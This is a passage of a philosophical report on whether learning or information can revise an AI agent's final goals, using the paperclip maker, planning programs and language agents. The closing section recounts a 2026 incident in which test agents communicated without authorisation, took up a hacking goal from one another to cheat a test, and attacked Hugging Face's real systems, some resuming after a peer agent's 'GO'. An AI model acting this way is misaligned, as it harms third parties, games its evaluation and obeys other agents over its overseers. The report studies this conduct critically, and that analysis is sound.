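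Müller and Cannon think that defenders of the argument could rescue it only by adding one of two assumptions. The first is that no goal is better than another, so there is nothing to learn by reflecting on goals. The second is that a machine might know which goals were better and not be moved by that knowledge. Müller and Cannon rightly point out that either assumption needs an argument, but so does their own suggestion that reflection would change the machine's goal. Their main evidence is that reflection sometimes changes people's goals, and we don't know whether this happens because people are intelligent or because of something else about them.

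According to Häggström, people's final goals change because people don't know clearly what those goals are, or if they have any. They try out one after another and are easily influenced by those around them. He says the paperclip maker, in contrast, knows exactly what it wants, and the closest human equivalent to its dedication may be that of an addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin.

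This comparison gives his case little support, since few people believe that addicts think clearly. But we may call the addict irrational because his craving overrides his other desires, such as his desire for his mother's welfare. The paperclip maker has no other final desires that its desire for paperclips could override, so it may not be irrational in this way. Its resemblance to an addict therefore doesn't show that it is irrational, and the variety of human goals doesn't show that rational agents must be able to revise theirs.

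### Where a new final goal could come from

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, offers a reason to expect that a machine with general intelligence would revise its goal. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can choose its own means in unfamiliar situations. Philosophers since Kant have used the word in a stronger sense, for an agent's ability to choose its own goals. Totschnig argues that an artificial agent could be autonomous in this sense.

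He accepts that two obvious arguments for this view are inconclusive. One is that people revise their final goals, so machines should be able to as well. The other is that a machine that never reconsidered its goal would seem obstinate rather than intelligent. Bostrom and others can reply that people revise their goals because their minds are muddled, and that we shouldn't expect machines to share our ideas about obstinacy.

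Totschnig thinks his own argument is decisive. He argues that a machine with general intelligence would understand that a goal gets its authority from some value or principle it serves, and isn't just a brute fact about an agent. If the machine found no such value or principle behind making paperclips, it would conclude that its goal was invalid and adopt one it could justify. Totschnig thinks this would happen whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the machine's own will.

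Like Millgram's argument against desiring at will, the argument assumes that every goal needs support from something else. Instrumentalists deny this. On their view, a perfectly informed machine would know that nothing justified its goal, and would see no problem with that. Even if Totschnig is right about the nature of goals, the machine's knowledge might not affect what it wanted, just as the robot's laser kept firing although its side module was horrified by what the robot was doing.

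*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map makes a destination easier to reach but doesn't provide one. The paper concludes that an agent can acquire new beliefs by itself, while new desires must come from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

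The paper calls a desire "productive" if it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive, because it can combine with a belief that there is salad nearby to produce a desire for the salad. The desire to make as many paperclips as possible is also productive. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, has a far less productive desire, which is to arrange the pieces into a winning position. It may come to want to move a pawn, but it will never want to persuade more people to play. The paper argues that unproductive desires can't give rise to more productive ones, and therefore that a program like AlphaZero can't turn itself into something like the paperclip maker.

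A goal representation can be productive without being very expressive. One that could hold only the simple content "as many paperclips as possible" would have almost no expressiveness, but it would be productive because the machine's beliefs about mines, factories and people could all combine with it. The machine would need a more expressive representation for its subgoals, such as buying a particular mine by Thursday.

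If the paper is right, machines can satisfy the weak thesis, but their beliefs can't revise their final goals without help from another desire or from outside. But the rats suggest that the paper leaves something out. A thirsty rat that tastes sugar water comes to want it, and if Butlin is right that a drive is not a desire, this new desire doesn't come from an earlier one. One possible reply is that natural selection gave rats their thirst, so the influence came from outside. However, natural selection or a programmer could also produce an agent whose beliefs revised its final goals. If producing such an agent counts as outside influence, the paper's claim is true but doesn't conflict with the strong thesis.

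### When the picture of the world changes

Totschnig also has an argument that doesn't assume goals need justification. What a goal requires of an agent depends on how the agent understands the concepts in it, and a learning agent's understanding changes. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had left us instructions to collect as much as possible of phlogiston, the substance people once thought burning things released. We now know that phlogiston doesn't exist. We could conclude that the instructions are impossible to follow, or we could ask what the chemist would have wanted if he had known about oxygen. Totschnig compares this problem to the long debate about how to interpret an old constitution.

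In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this problem an "ontological crisis" in an artificial agent. An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things it believes exist. If its goal refers to something in that ontology, and the agent then adopts a better ontology that doesn't include it, the agent can no longer use the goal to decide what to do. Wei Dai's robot would face such a crisis if it learned that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. Bostrom mentions the problem only in a footnote, where he says that an agent might change how it represents a goal to carry it over into a new ontology.

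Suppose the paperclip maker starts with a model in which the world contains objects such as desks, people and paperclips. Its goal gives each state of the world a score, *U*, equal to the number of paperclips in it. Then it replaces this model with one that contains only atoms and their positions. It can keep its goal if it has a rule, *f*, that says which arrangement of objects each arrangement of atoms amounts to. The score of a state *s* in the new model is then:

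new score of *s* = *U*(*f*(*s*))

If the rule classifies every arrangement correctly, the same states of affairs satisfy the machine's goal as before, so the machine has only restated the goal without changing its content. But the old goal may not settle which rule is correct. Petersen asks whether a paperclip would still count if it were only 20 nanometres long. Two rules might agree about every paperclip ever made but disagree about this one. An ordinary three-centimetre paperclip is 1.5 million times as long, so its metal would make about three billion billion of the tiny ones. The machine would therefore follow very different plans depending on which rule it adopted.

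Petersen also asks whether something counts as a paperclip if it could never clip paper, because all the paper and all the people have been turned into paperclips. If the machine decided that paperclips have to be useful, it would be much less dangerous. Either answer would make its goal more exact, as the middle thesis requires. If the machine had wanted to make paperclips from a material that turned out not to exist, it would lose that desire under its new model, which the middle thesis also requires.

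It doesn't follow that every learning agent must satisfy the middle thesis. Many programs learn without ever replacing their basic model. A chess program, for example, may improve for years, but it will never replace its model of the pieces and rules. An agent could also keep its old model just for scoring outcomes and use the new one for everything else, though it might then behave like the robot that kept shooting at cells.

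An agent can also avoid the crisis by having a goal that refers only to what it observes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey of open problems, describes two ways to write down a goal. One gives a score to each complete history of the world, including the parts the agent can't see. The other gives a probability to each observation, with high probabilities for the observations the agent is trying to bring about. For example, an animal whose goal gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees will be "surprised" by cold and will act to get warm. It could replace its whole theory of heat and still have the same goal, because a reading of 37 degrees would be the same observation as before.

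Goals about an agent's own observations have a disadvantage. Petersen points out that if the paperclip maker's goal was to see large piles of paperclips through its camera, it might learn to stare at photographs of them. An agent that aims at something beyond its observations can't achieve its goal this way.

Levine also reports some progress on translating between models. John Wentworth and David Lorell have found conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have concepts that we can translate into each other. This would help if the paperclip maker's new model agreed with the old one about everything the old one could predict, but it would help less if the old model was wrong, as the theory of phlogiston was.

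The middle thesis is therefore most plausible for agents that aim at something in the world and can replace their basic picture of it. People and the paperclip maker in Bostrom's story are both agents of this kind. The argument should appeal to Humeans, since it doesn't involve criticising any final desire. Its only claim is that an agent that can't restate its goal will fail to achieve it.

The forum post *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* draws the stronger conclusion that intelligence and final goals are not independent, because a goal's meaning becomes richer as the agent's understanding grows. A simple program may aim at a certain shape and colour that we call cheese, while a more intelligent one would understand much more about what cheese is. A commenter replied that we could describe both programs' goals from one fixed point of view outside them. This seems right if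 there is an exact translation. Otherwise, someone outside the machine would have to decide whether tiny paperclips count, and the original goal wouldn't settle the question for them either.

### Learning a final goal

Petersen thinks that almost any realistic goal would leave such gaps, and that nobody could fill them all in advance. Even giving a machine a sample paperclip and telling it to make more like it wouldn't settle whether the copies had to share the sample's history or the dust on its surface. The machine would therefore have to learn what its final goal was. But learning a final goal seems to raise a problem that Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine adjusts its goal for a reason, that reason must come from a further standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

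Petersen answers that the machine can use coherence as its standard. When people reason this way, they look for a set of beliefs and desires that fit together, and any of them may have to change to fit the others. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids very short paperclips has to change. Coherence can guide this change, but Petersen thinks it is too formal to be a goal itself. He gives the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer above money. We could say that Scrooge always wanted happiness, but Petersen, like Millgram, thinks this goal is too vague to help.

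Petersen then argues that coherence would lead a superintelligent machine towards ethics. He starts from the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the man who ignores future Tuesdays. Her character, Hortense, books an operation without anaesthetic for a Tuesday to save a little money. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks this makes her look more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. To be coherent, an agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

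A machine can copy itself, so it may find no sharp line between its future self and another machine that continues its work. It would see itself as one stage in a series that passes on a goal and that began with the people who designed it. They wanted paperclips for holding paper together, so the machine would aim to make useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on an office supply shop, her goals were connected with other people's. To make its own goal coherent, the machine would end up weighing everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

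The first part of this argument supports the middle thesis well, but the part about designers is weaker. When people learn that natural selection shaped them to have as many descendants as possible, they don't usually conclude that this is what they really want. A machine might likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips and treat this as an interesting piece of history. Petersen mentions another difficulty, which he credits to Allan Gibbard. A tyrant like Caligula could aim to maximise suffering and have perfectly coherent goals. Someone who begins with cruel desires may become more coherent by becoming more thoroughly cruel.

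Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He also admits that his argument wouldn't apply if someone could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so precisely that the machine had nothing to learn about its goal. Totschnig thinks this is impossible, because technical terms also depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second. But a theory can change without changing which pieces of wire count as paperclips, so a precise enough goal might survive most of what the machine could discover.

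### A machine that aims at what its owner wants

Designers could instead give the machine a goal that specifies where to find the missing details. Suppose its final goal is to make whatever its owner wants, and it can make product A or product B. Based on her past orders, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to her wanting A and 0.3 to her wanting B. The right product has a value of 10, and the wrong one has a value of −20 because it wastes the steel. Asking her reduces the value by 1, and we assume for simplicity that she always answers correctly.

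| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Make A without asking | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) | 1 |
| Make B without asking | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) | −11 |
| Ask, then make what she says | 10 − 1 | 9 |

The machine should ask, because it is uncertain what she wants. If the probability that she wants A is *p*, making A without asking is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20. This is more than 9, the value of asking, only if *p* is greater than 29/30, so the machine should ask unless it is about 97 per cent sure. If it started out completely certain that she wanted A, it would never ask, and by the standard rule for learning from evidence, nothing she said could change its mind.

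Suppose she answers "B". The machine now aims to make B, but its final goal need not have changed. If B is what she wanted, making B would have satisfied that goal even before she spoke, and making A would not. Her answer gave the machine a true belief about what would satisfy its goal, and the belief and the goal together produced a plan. This is the combination reply again, and it is stronger here than when a Humean said that Anna wanted "whatever matters", because the owner's wants are a definite matter of fact that the machine can find out about by asking.

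Her answer might do more than this if she hadn't already made up her mind. Suppose she first thinks about it when the machine asks, and decides on B. Before that, nothing about her settled whether A or B would satisfy the machine's goal. By deciding, she makes her vague desire more exact, as Ruth did when she decided what would count as a warm house. The machine's goal is still to make whatever she wants, but there is now a fact about what that is.

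We could test whether the machine's final goal had changed by having the owner change her mind the next day. If the machine switches to A when she asks, it still aims at what she wants. If it keeps making B because that is now its final goal, her first answer changed that goal. Only in the second case would information have revised a final goal, and that machine would serve her less well. This is some evidence against assuming that a machine is more rational when its final goals are more open to change.

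The example simplifies "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. In the cooperative version, a person and a machine are both rewarded for achieving the person's goal, but at first only the person knows what it is, so the machine has a reason to watch and ask, and the person has a reason to teach.

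By 2026 this was not the usual way to build artificial agents. Levine writes that the main technique was ordinary reinforcement learning, in which designers choose the reward. He describes inverse reinforcement learning as a subfield and reports that, without further assumptions, nobody can work out both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour. The same behaviour fits many combinations of the two, as Ruth's turn of the dial did. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if we already know an agent's goal, then under certain conditions its choices across many altered situations reveal its causal model of the parts of its environment that matter to that goal. The owner's machine has to learn the goal instead, so it must assume something about what she believes.

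Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises a difficulty for any machine meant to learn its final values. To judge one value against another, the machine seems to need a further standard, as in Hume's dilemma. The owner's machine avoids this problem because its designers have already given it a final value, and it only has to learn what the owner wants. But the designers must still define exactly what counts as what she wants. If the machine aims at whatever she says she wants, it might persuade her to ask for something easy. If it aims at whatever she wants at the time of delivery, it might try to change her tastes.

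The machine would also differ from the paperclip maker in how it treats its goal. The paperclip maker would resist a new goal unless the change led to more paperclips. But suppose the machine's owner sells her business and wants it to serve the buyer instead of her. The machine would accept the new goal because she wanted it to, and afterwards it would ignore her orders. A belief about her wishes would have revised its final goal. A Humean could accept this, because the old goal gave the machine a reason to adopt the new one.

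## Planning programs and language-model agents

The paperclip maker is imaginary, but programmers have built much simpler agents whose goals anyone can read in the code. Many follow a design called belief-desire-intention, or BDI, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. A BDI agent forms some of its goals as it runs, partly from its beliefs, so we can see which parts of its motivation those beliefs affect and which they don't.

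### The belief-desire-intention loop

People want many things that they can't have together, so they choose some to pursue. BDI programs represent this choice with a third state, intention, which is a desire that the program has adopted to pursue. A program's intentions must be compatible with one another, though its desires may conflict. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the program as a loop of roughly four steps.

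1. The program updates its beliefs from what its sensors report and tries to remove any contradictions.
2. It generates desires from its beliefs and its current intentions. Programmers call this option generation.
3. It filters the desires, and those that are achievable and consistent become intentions.
4. It selects a plan for its intentions and acts.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building, and two rules generate its desires. If a parcel is waiting for someone who is in the building, the robot wants to take it to that person. If its battery is below 20 per cent, it wants to recharge. At two o'clock, with the battery at 21 per cent, a parcel arrives for Priya, who works on the third floor. The robot believes she is in, so the first rule generates a desire to take her the parcel. Nothing conflicts with this desire, so it becomes an intention, and the robot selects its plan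 of taking the lift.

On the way to the lift, the battery falls to 19 per cent, and the second rule produces a desire to recharge. The robot believes that the trip will use only 6 per cent, so it can deliver the parcel first and recharge afterwards. It then finds the lift out of order. Most BDI programs choose from plans that their programmers wrote in advance, and this robot has no plan for reaching the third floor without a lift. The filter drops the delivery and the robot goes to recharge. While it is charging, the front desk reports that Priya has gone home. When the lift starts working again, the robot no longer wants to go to the third floor, because the first rule doesn't apply.

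The robot's beliefs affected its goals at two steps. The news about the lift removed an intention at step 3 but not the desire behind it, much as a £300 fare might make Anna give up a visit she would still like to make. The news about Priya removed the desire itself at step 2, as the fire removed Ruth's desire for a warm house.

Nothing the robot learned changed the two rules. If it found out that everyone threw their parcels away unopened, it would keep delivering them. A Humean can say that the first rule is the robot's only real desire about parcels, and that it combined with a belief about Priya to send the robot upstairs. This is the combination reply, and it is more convincing here than in Anna's case because we can point to the unchanging rule in the code.

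The robot doesn't even clearly satisfy the weak thesis. Recharging is a means to delivering parcels, but only the programmer knows that. If someone fitted a battery that worked well down to 1 per cent, and told the robot so, it would still stop to recharge at 19 per cent. A better program would infer from its beliefs about batteries that it needed to recharge to deliver parcels, and would drop the goal of recharging when those beliefs changed.

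The programmer could also add a rule for changing the first rule, so that the robot stops wanting to deliver a sender's parcels once it believes people throw most of them away. The Humean would then call the new rule the robot's deeper desire. This reply is less convincing if the new rule only lists conditions for editing the old one, because it then doesn't represent any outcome the robot is trying to bring about.

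### Thomason's logic of wishes and wants

The logician Richmond Thomason thought that planning programs had too little control over their goals. In *Desires and Defaults*, Thomason (2010) points out that such programs usually receive their goals as part of the problem and never judge a goal unworthy and discard it. People often do. For example, someone planning a long-awaited holiday may find that the itinerary costs too much and requires too much travel time, and decide to visit fewer places.

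Thomason distinguishes wishes from wants. Wishes are the desires people start with, which often conflict and may be impossible to satisfy. Wants are the ones that remain as practical goals. His logic describes how an agent gets from wishes to wants by using default rules, which apply unless something overrides them. Some of these rules express beliefs and others express desires.

| Kind of rule | Content |
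|---|---|
| Belief | Coffee is available. |
| Desire | If coffee is available, I'd like to have decaf. |
| Belief | If coffee is available, decaf is available. |
| Belief | To have decaf, I'll need to order it. |

The agent applies the rules until they yield nothing new, and ends up wanting decaf and ordering it. Its belief that coffee is available produces a new want by triggering a conditional wish that the agent already had and that stays the same. Thomason's logic therefore gives a precise model of the combination reply.

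In another example, a hiker believes that it will rain and that rain will make her wet, but she would like to stay dry. If desire rules had the same force as belief rules, she could reasonably conclude that she will stay dry simply because she would like to. Thomason prevents this by giving belief rules priority, so her belief that she will get wet defeats her wish, and staying dry doesn't become one of her goals.

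The rules often allow more than one set of conclusions. Once the hiker is wet, she would like to change into dry clothes, but she would have to walk home for them, and she dislikes the idea of walking for another two hours. In one set of conclusions she walks home and gets dry, and in the other she stays wet and avoids the walk. The logic produces both sets but gives no way to choose between them. Thomason thinks that choice should be made with numerical utilities.

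Giving beliefs priority doesn't prevent all wishful thinking. Suppose someone would like decaf, knows that she can have it only if the café stocks it, and has no idea whether it does. None of her beliefs contradicts her wish, so under the rules she can conclude that she will have decaf, and therefore that the café stocks it. Thomason addresses this by adding actions to the logic. A plan then counts as a solution only if the goal follows from the agent's beliefs together with the steps of the plan. Ordering decaf doesn't cause the café to stock it, so she can't rely on that plan until she has some reason to believe that the café has decaf.

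Whether this supports the middle thesis depends on what we count as a desire. The hiker's rules still include her wish not to get wet, and staying dry would become a goal again if the forecast improved. If her wish is the desire, her beliefs have only suspended it. On the action-based theory, though, the desire is more plausibly her want, which her beliefs did cancel. The logic also suggests why a rational agent must be able to drop goals in light of its beliefs. If an agent could neither drop an impossible goal nor engage in wishful thinking, it would keep looking for a plan that didn't exist.

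Thomason admits that his logic can't express some ordinary desires. In this report's terms, an agent limited to it has wants that are impressible but not very expressive. The hiker can want to be home eventually, but she can't want to be home before her guests arrive, or want her house to stay dry from now on. She might get home after the guests had left and still have achieved her goal.

### Learning what to want

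In the examples so far, a programmer or logician wrote the rules that generate desires. A program could instead learn them from data. Agiollo and Omicini looked for attempts to do this in 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI agents or similar designs. Forty-six of the papers use machine learning to represent an agent's beliefs, and fewer use it to represent desires. None uses it for option generation, the step in which beliefs and intentions produce new desires.

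Agiollo and Omicini suggest that designers may avoid this because option generation has to be reliable. A language model might invent irrelevant or impossible options. They propose that a learned model suggest goals and a logic-based program check them, which would resemble Thomason's filter.

The finding covers only the papers they selected, partly by reading the first five pages of results for each search. It doesn't rule out programs that learn what to want. Half of the papers rely on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and Agiollo and Omicini note that many agent designs now generate options implicitly, as part of a single learned process. Such an agent may well acquire new goals from what it learns, but we can't identify the step where this happens.

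### Goals stored as sentences

Some agents built on language models keep their goals where we can read them. In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss what they call language agents, programs that keep their observations, beliefs, plans and goals in text files and use a language model to choose what to do based on them.

The main example comes from an experiment by Park and colleagues (2023), who filled a simulated town called Smallville with language agents. Each agent starts with a short written description of its job, relationships and goals. During the day, the program records the agent's observations in ordinary sentences. The language model scores these memories for importance and picks out those relevant to the agent's situation. From time to time it also draws general conclusions from the memories, including some about the agent's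 values. It then writes a plan for the day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens.

One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it desired a successful party, and that this desire consisted in having a sentence with that content among its stored goals.

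Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend this by going through theories of desire. The agent seems to meet Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, since its invitations would tend to produce a good party if it was right about who lived in the town. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think that desires also direct attention, and the Smallville agents consult their goals when deciding which new observations to attend to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent also passes Dennett's test, because its many conversations would have little in common without the goal of a party. Bennett's stricter test required the same kind of unity.

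Theories on which desire involves consciousness make it harder to argue that language-model agents have desires. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent that can't feel anything has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from duty without any pleasure, and that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. The first reply is a good objection to the pleasure theory. The second is weaker, because our confidence about the aliens' desires might rest on an assumption that creatures who behave like that probably have feelings.

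A different worry is that the goal sentence has little effect by itself. "You want to hold a party" is a line of text, stored in much the same way as "The café opens at eight". It leads to action only because training has given the language model a tendency to write plans that suit the character described. Perhaps the agent has only beliefs about what its character wants, and this tendency provides all of its motivation.

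Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the program around the model gives each sentence its role by determining how the model uses it. This is reasonable on any theory that defines desires by what they do. Such theories allow an agent to store its desires in the same format as its beliefs, and the agent as a whole does act to bring the party about.

The worry does raise a question about the combination reply. Agiollo and Omicini list the Smallville agents among those whose language model doesn't keep learning while the agent runs. So the model's tendencies stay fixed, like the delivery robot's two rules, while the sentences change. The tendency to act in character doesn't stand for any outcome, since it would produce a party for one character and a quiet evening for another. So it isn't a goal representation by the definition used here, though a Humean might call it the agent's one final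 desire. It is more like the drive that, on Butlin's view, changes what a rat wants without being a desire itself.

If so, a language agent could come close to what the strong thesis requires. Suppose one of the Smallville agents records several mornings spent helping a neighbour in the garden. The model generates the statement that the agent values looking after plants, and adds it to the agent's memory. The agent then starts to plan its days around the garden. This looks a lot like Michelle's discovery that she liked reviving plants. But Michelle was thrilled by the tree, and Millgram treated her pleasure as evidence that the work was worth doing. The agent's record of what it did may contain no evidence that any of it was worthwhile.

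### List on intentional agency

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) argues that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and controls its actions through its own beliefs and goals. In his sense, an intentional agent acts on representations of how things are and how they should be. He thinks many AI systems already seem to be intentional agents.

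List takes his method from Dennett's intentional stance, but he doesn't want agency to depend on the observer. For List, a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is evidence that the system really has them, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

One objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which produce statistically likely text without any stable underlying states. They may give contradictory answers to different users, or to the same question in different words. List replies that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found that language models had learned representations of space and time. These representations were robust to changes in the wording of prompts, and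 individual units in the network reliably tracked places and dates.

This is good evidence that the models represent the world, but it is evidence about their beliefs rather than their goals. A model could contain an excellent map of New York without any tendency to go there. List's case for goals has to rest on how well attributing goals to a system explains what it does, and that will vary between systems.

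Another objection is that talk of goals is only a convenient shorthand for computation. List answers that we can describe the same thing at several levels. A voter's brain is made of firing neurons, but we still explain her vote by what she wants and believes. This answers the claim that having a mechanism rules out having goals, but it doesn't show that a particular system has goals, since a thermostat also has a mechanism.

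List's third condition is a better test. He says that a mental state causes an action, in the relevant sense, if the person would not have acted without the state and would have acted again with the same state in similar circumstances. For example, his intention to vote "yes" makes him raise his arm in a committee meeting. He would not have raised it without the intention, and he would still have raised it if the vote had come five minutes later.

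The first part of the test is easy to carry out on a language agent. We can delete the sentence about the party, run the simulation again and see whether anyone receives an invitation. The second part is harder to pass. Suppose we ask the agent, in 20 different wordings, whether it would rather finish the invitations or go for a walk. If it chooses the invitations 19 times, its goal explains the choice well. If it chooses them 11 times, and nearly always picks whichever option we mention first, the order of the options explains its choices better than the goal does. The contradictory answers that critics complain about would be evidence against a stable goal for the same reason.

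### Good and bad reasons for changing a goal

Stored sentences do well on both of the conditions from Ruth's dial. They are very expressive. A delivery robot with a language model could aim to take Priya her parcel before her guests arrive, unless she is on the phone, in which case it should leave the parcel with the colleague she trusts most. Neither a dial nor Thomason's logic could represent that goal.

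Sentences are also easy to change, but not every change shows that a goal is impressible. If an engineer types in a new goal, the robot's beliefs play no part in the change, just as an injection rather than a belief changed how salt-starved rats reacted to a lever. The goal is impressible if the robot reads a message, comes to believe it and revises the goal as a result. The message might report that the sender has recalled the parcel, which is a reason not to deliver it. If the message reports only that the parcel has a green label and the robot still gives up the delivery, the information has caused a change of goal without supporting it, as the green ink did with Anna.

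We could measure the difference by sending each of two robots 100 messages that give it a good reason to abandon a delivery and 100 that give it none, then counting how often each robot abandons the delivery.

| | Abandons after a good reason | Abandons after no good reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Robot B | 70 | 2 | 68 |

Robot A changes its goal 185 times and Robot B only 72 times. But A would behave almost the same way whatever the messages contained, while B's goals depend heavily on whether it has a reason to change them. B is more rational, although it ignores 30 good reasons. Counting only how often an agent departs from its original goal would not reveal this, because the count doesn't distinguish sensible changes from pointless ones.

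A real example of agents taking up a goal from messages occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Levine, hundreds of agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. Two reports published in August largely support this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their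 assigned tasks. They joined in because they thought it would help them all cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents, though some agents refused.

Levine's summary leaves out the agents' existing goal of passing the test. The messages may only have led many of them to believe that attacking the site would help them pass. Their final goal would then have stayed the same, and the case would illustrate only the weak thesis. It would also be a case of bad planning, because the attack did not improve their scores.

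That explanation doesn't fit all of the agents. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group, and METR found that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A Humean could still say that these agents already wanted to help other agents. OpenAI had trained models to work together on shared tasks and believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of this training, which is some independent evidence for such a desire. But a general tendency to cooperate, like the Smallville model's tendency to act in character, may not be a desire for an outcome.

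Whichever description is right, some of the agents changed course for bad reasons. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it recognised that it shouldn't cause unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and resumed. Permission from someone entitled to give it would have been relevant, but the other agent had no such authority, so its message gave the first no reason to resume. The agents that refused read similar messages and concluded that the attack was clearly unethical. They were less open to influence than the ones that joined in, and this made them more rational.

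The incident also shows why we can't simply infer an agent's goals from what it writes. The written reasoning of the agents that refused matched what they did, but others wrote that the attack was out of bounds and took part anyway. These findings are somewhat uncertain because METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

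OpenAI later tested how much an agent's surroundings affect such behaviour. It measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. Running the model with the instructions and supporting software of the public version of ChatGPT could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100.

The comparison doesn't show that the model's goals changed. The instructions may have given it a different goal or a reason against one way of pursuing the same goal, or the software may have made breaking in harder. To find out, we could keep the software the same and compare instructions that give the model good reasons to stay within its task with instructions that only sound firm. If both kinds worked equally well, the model would be easy to steer but closer to Robot A than to Robot B.
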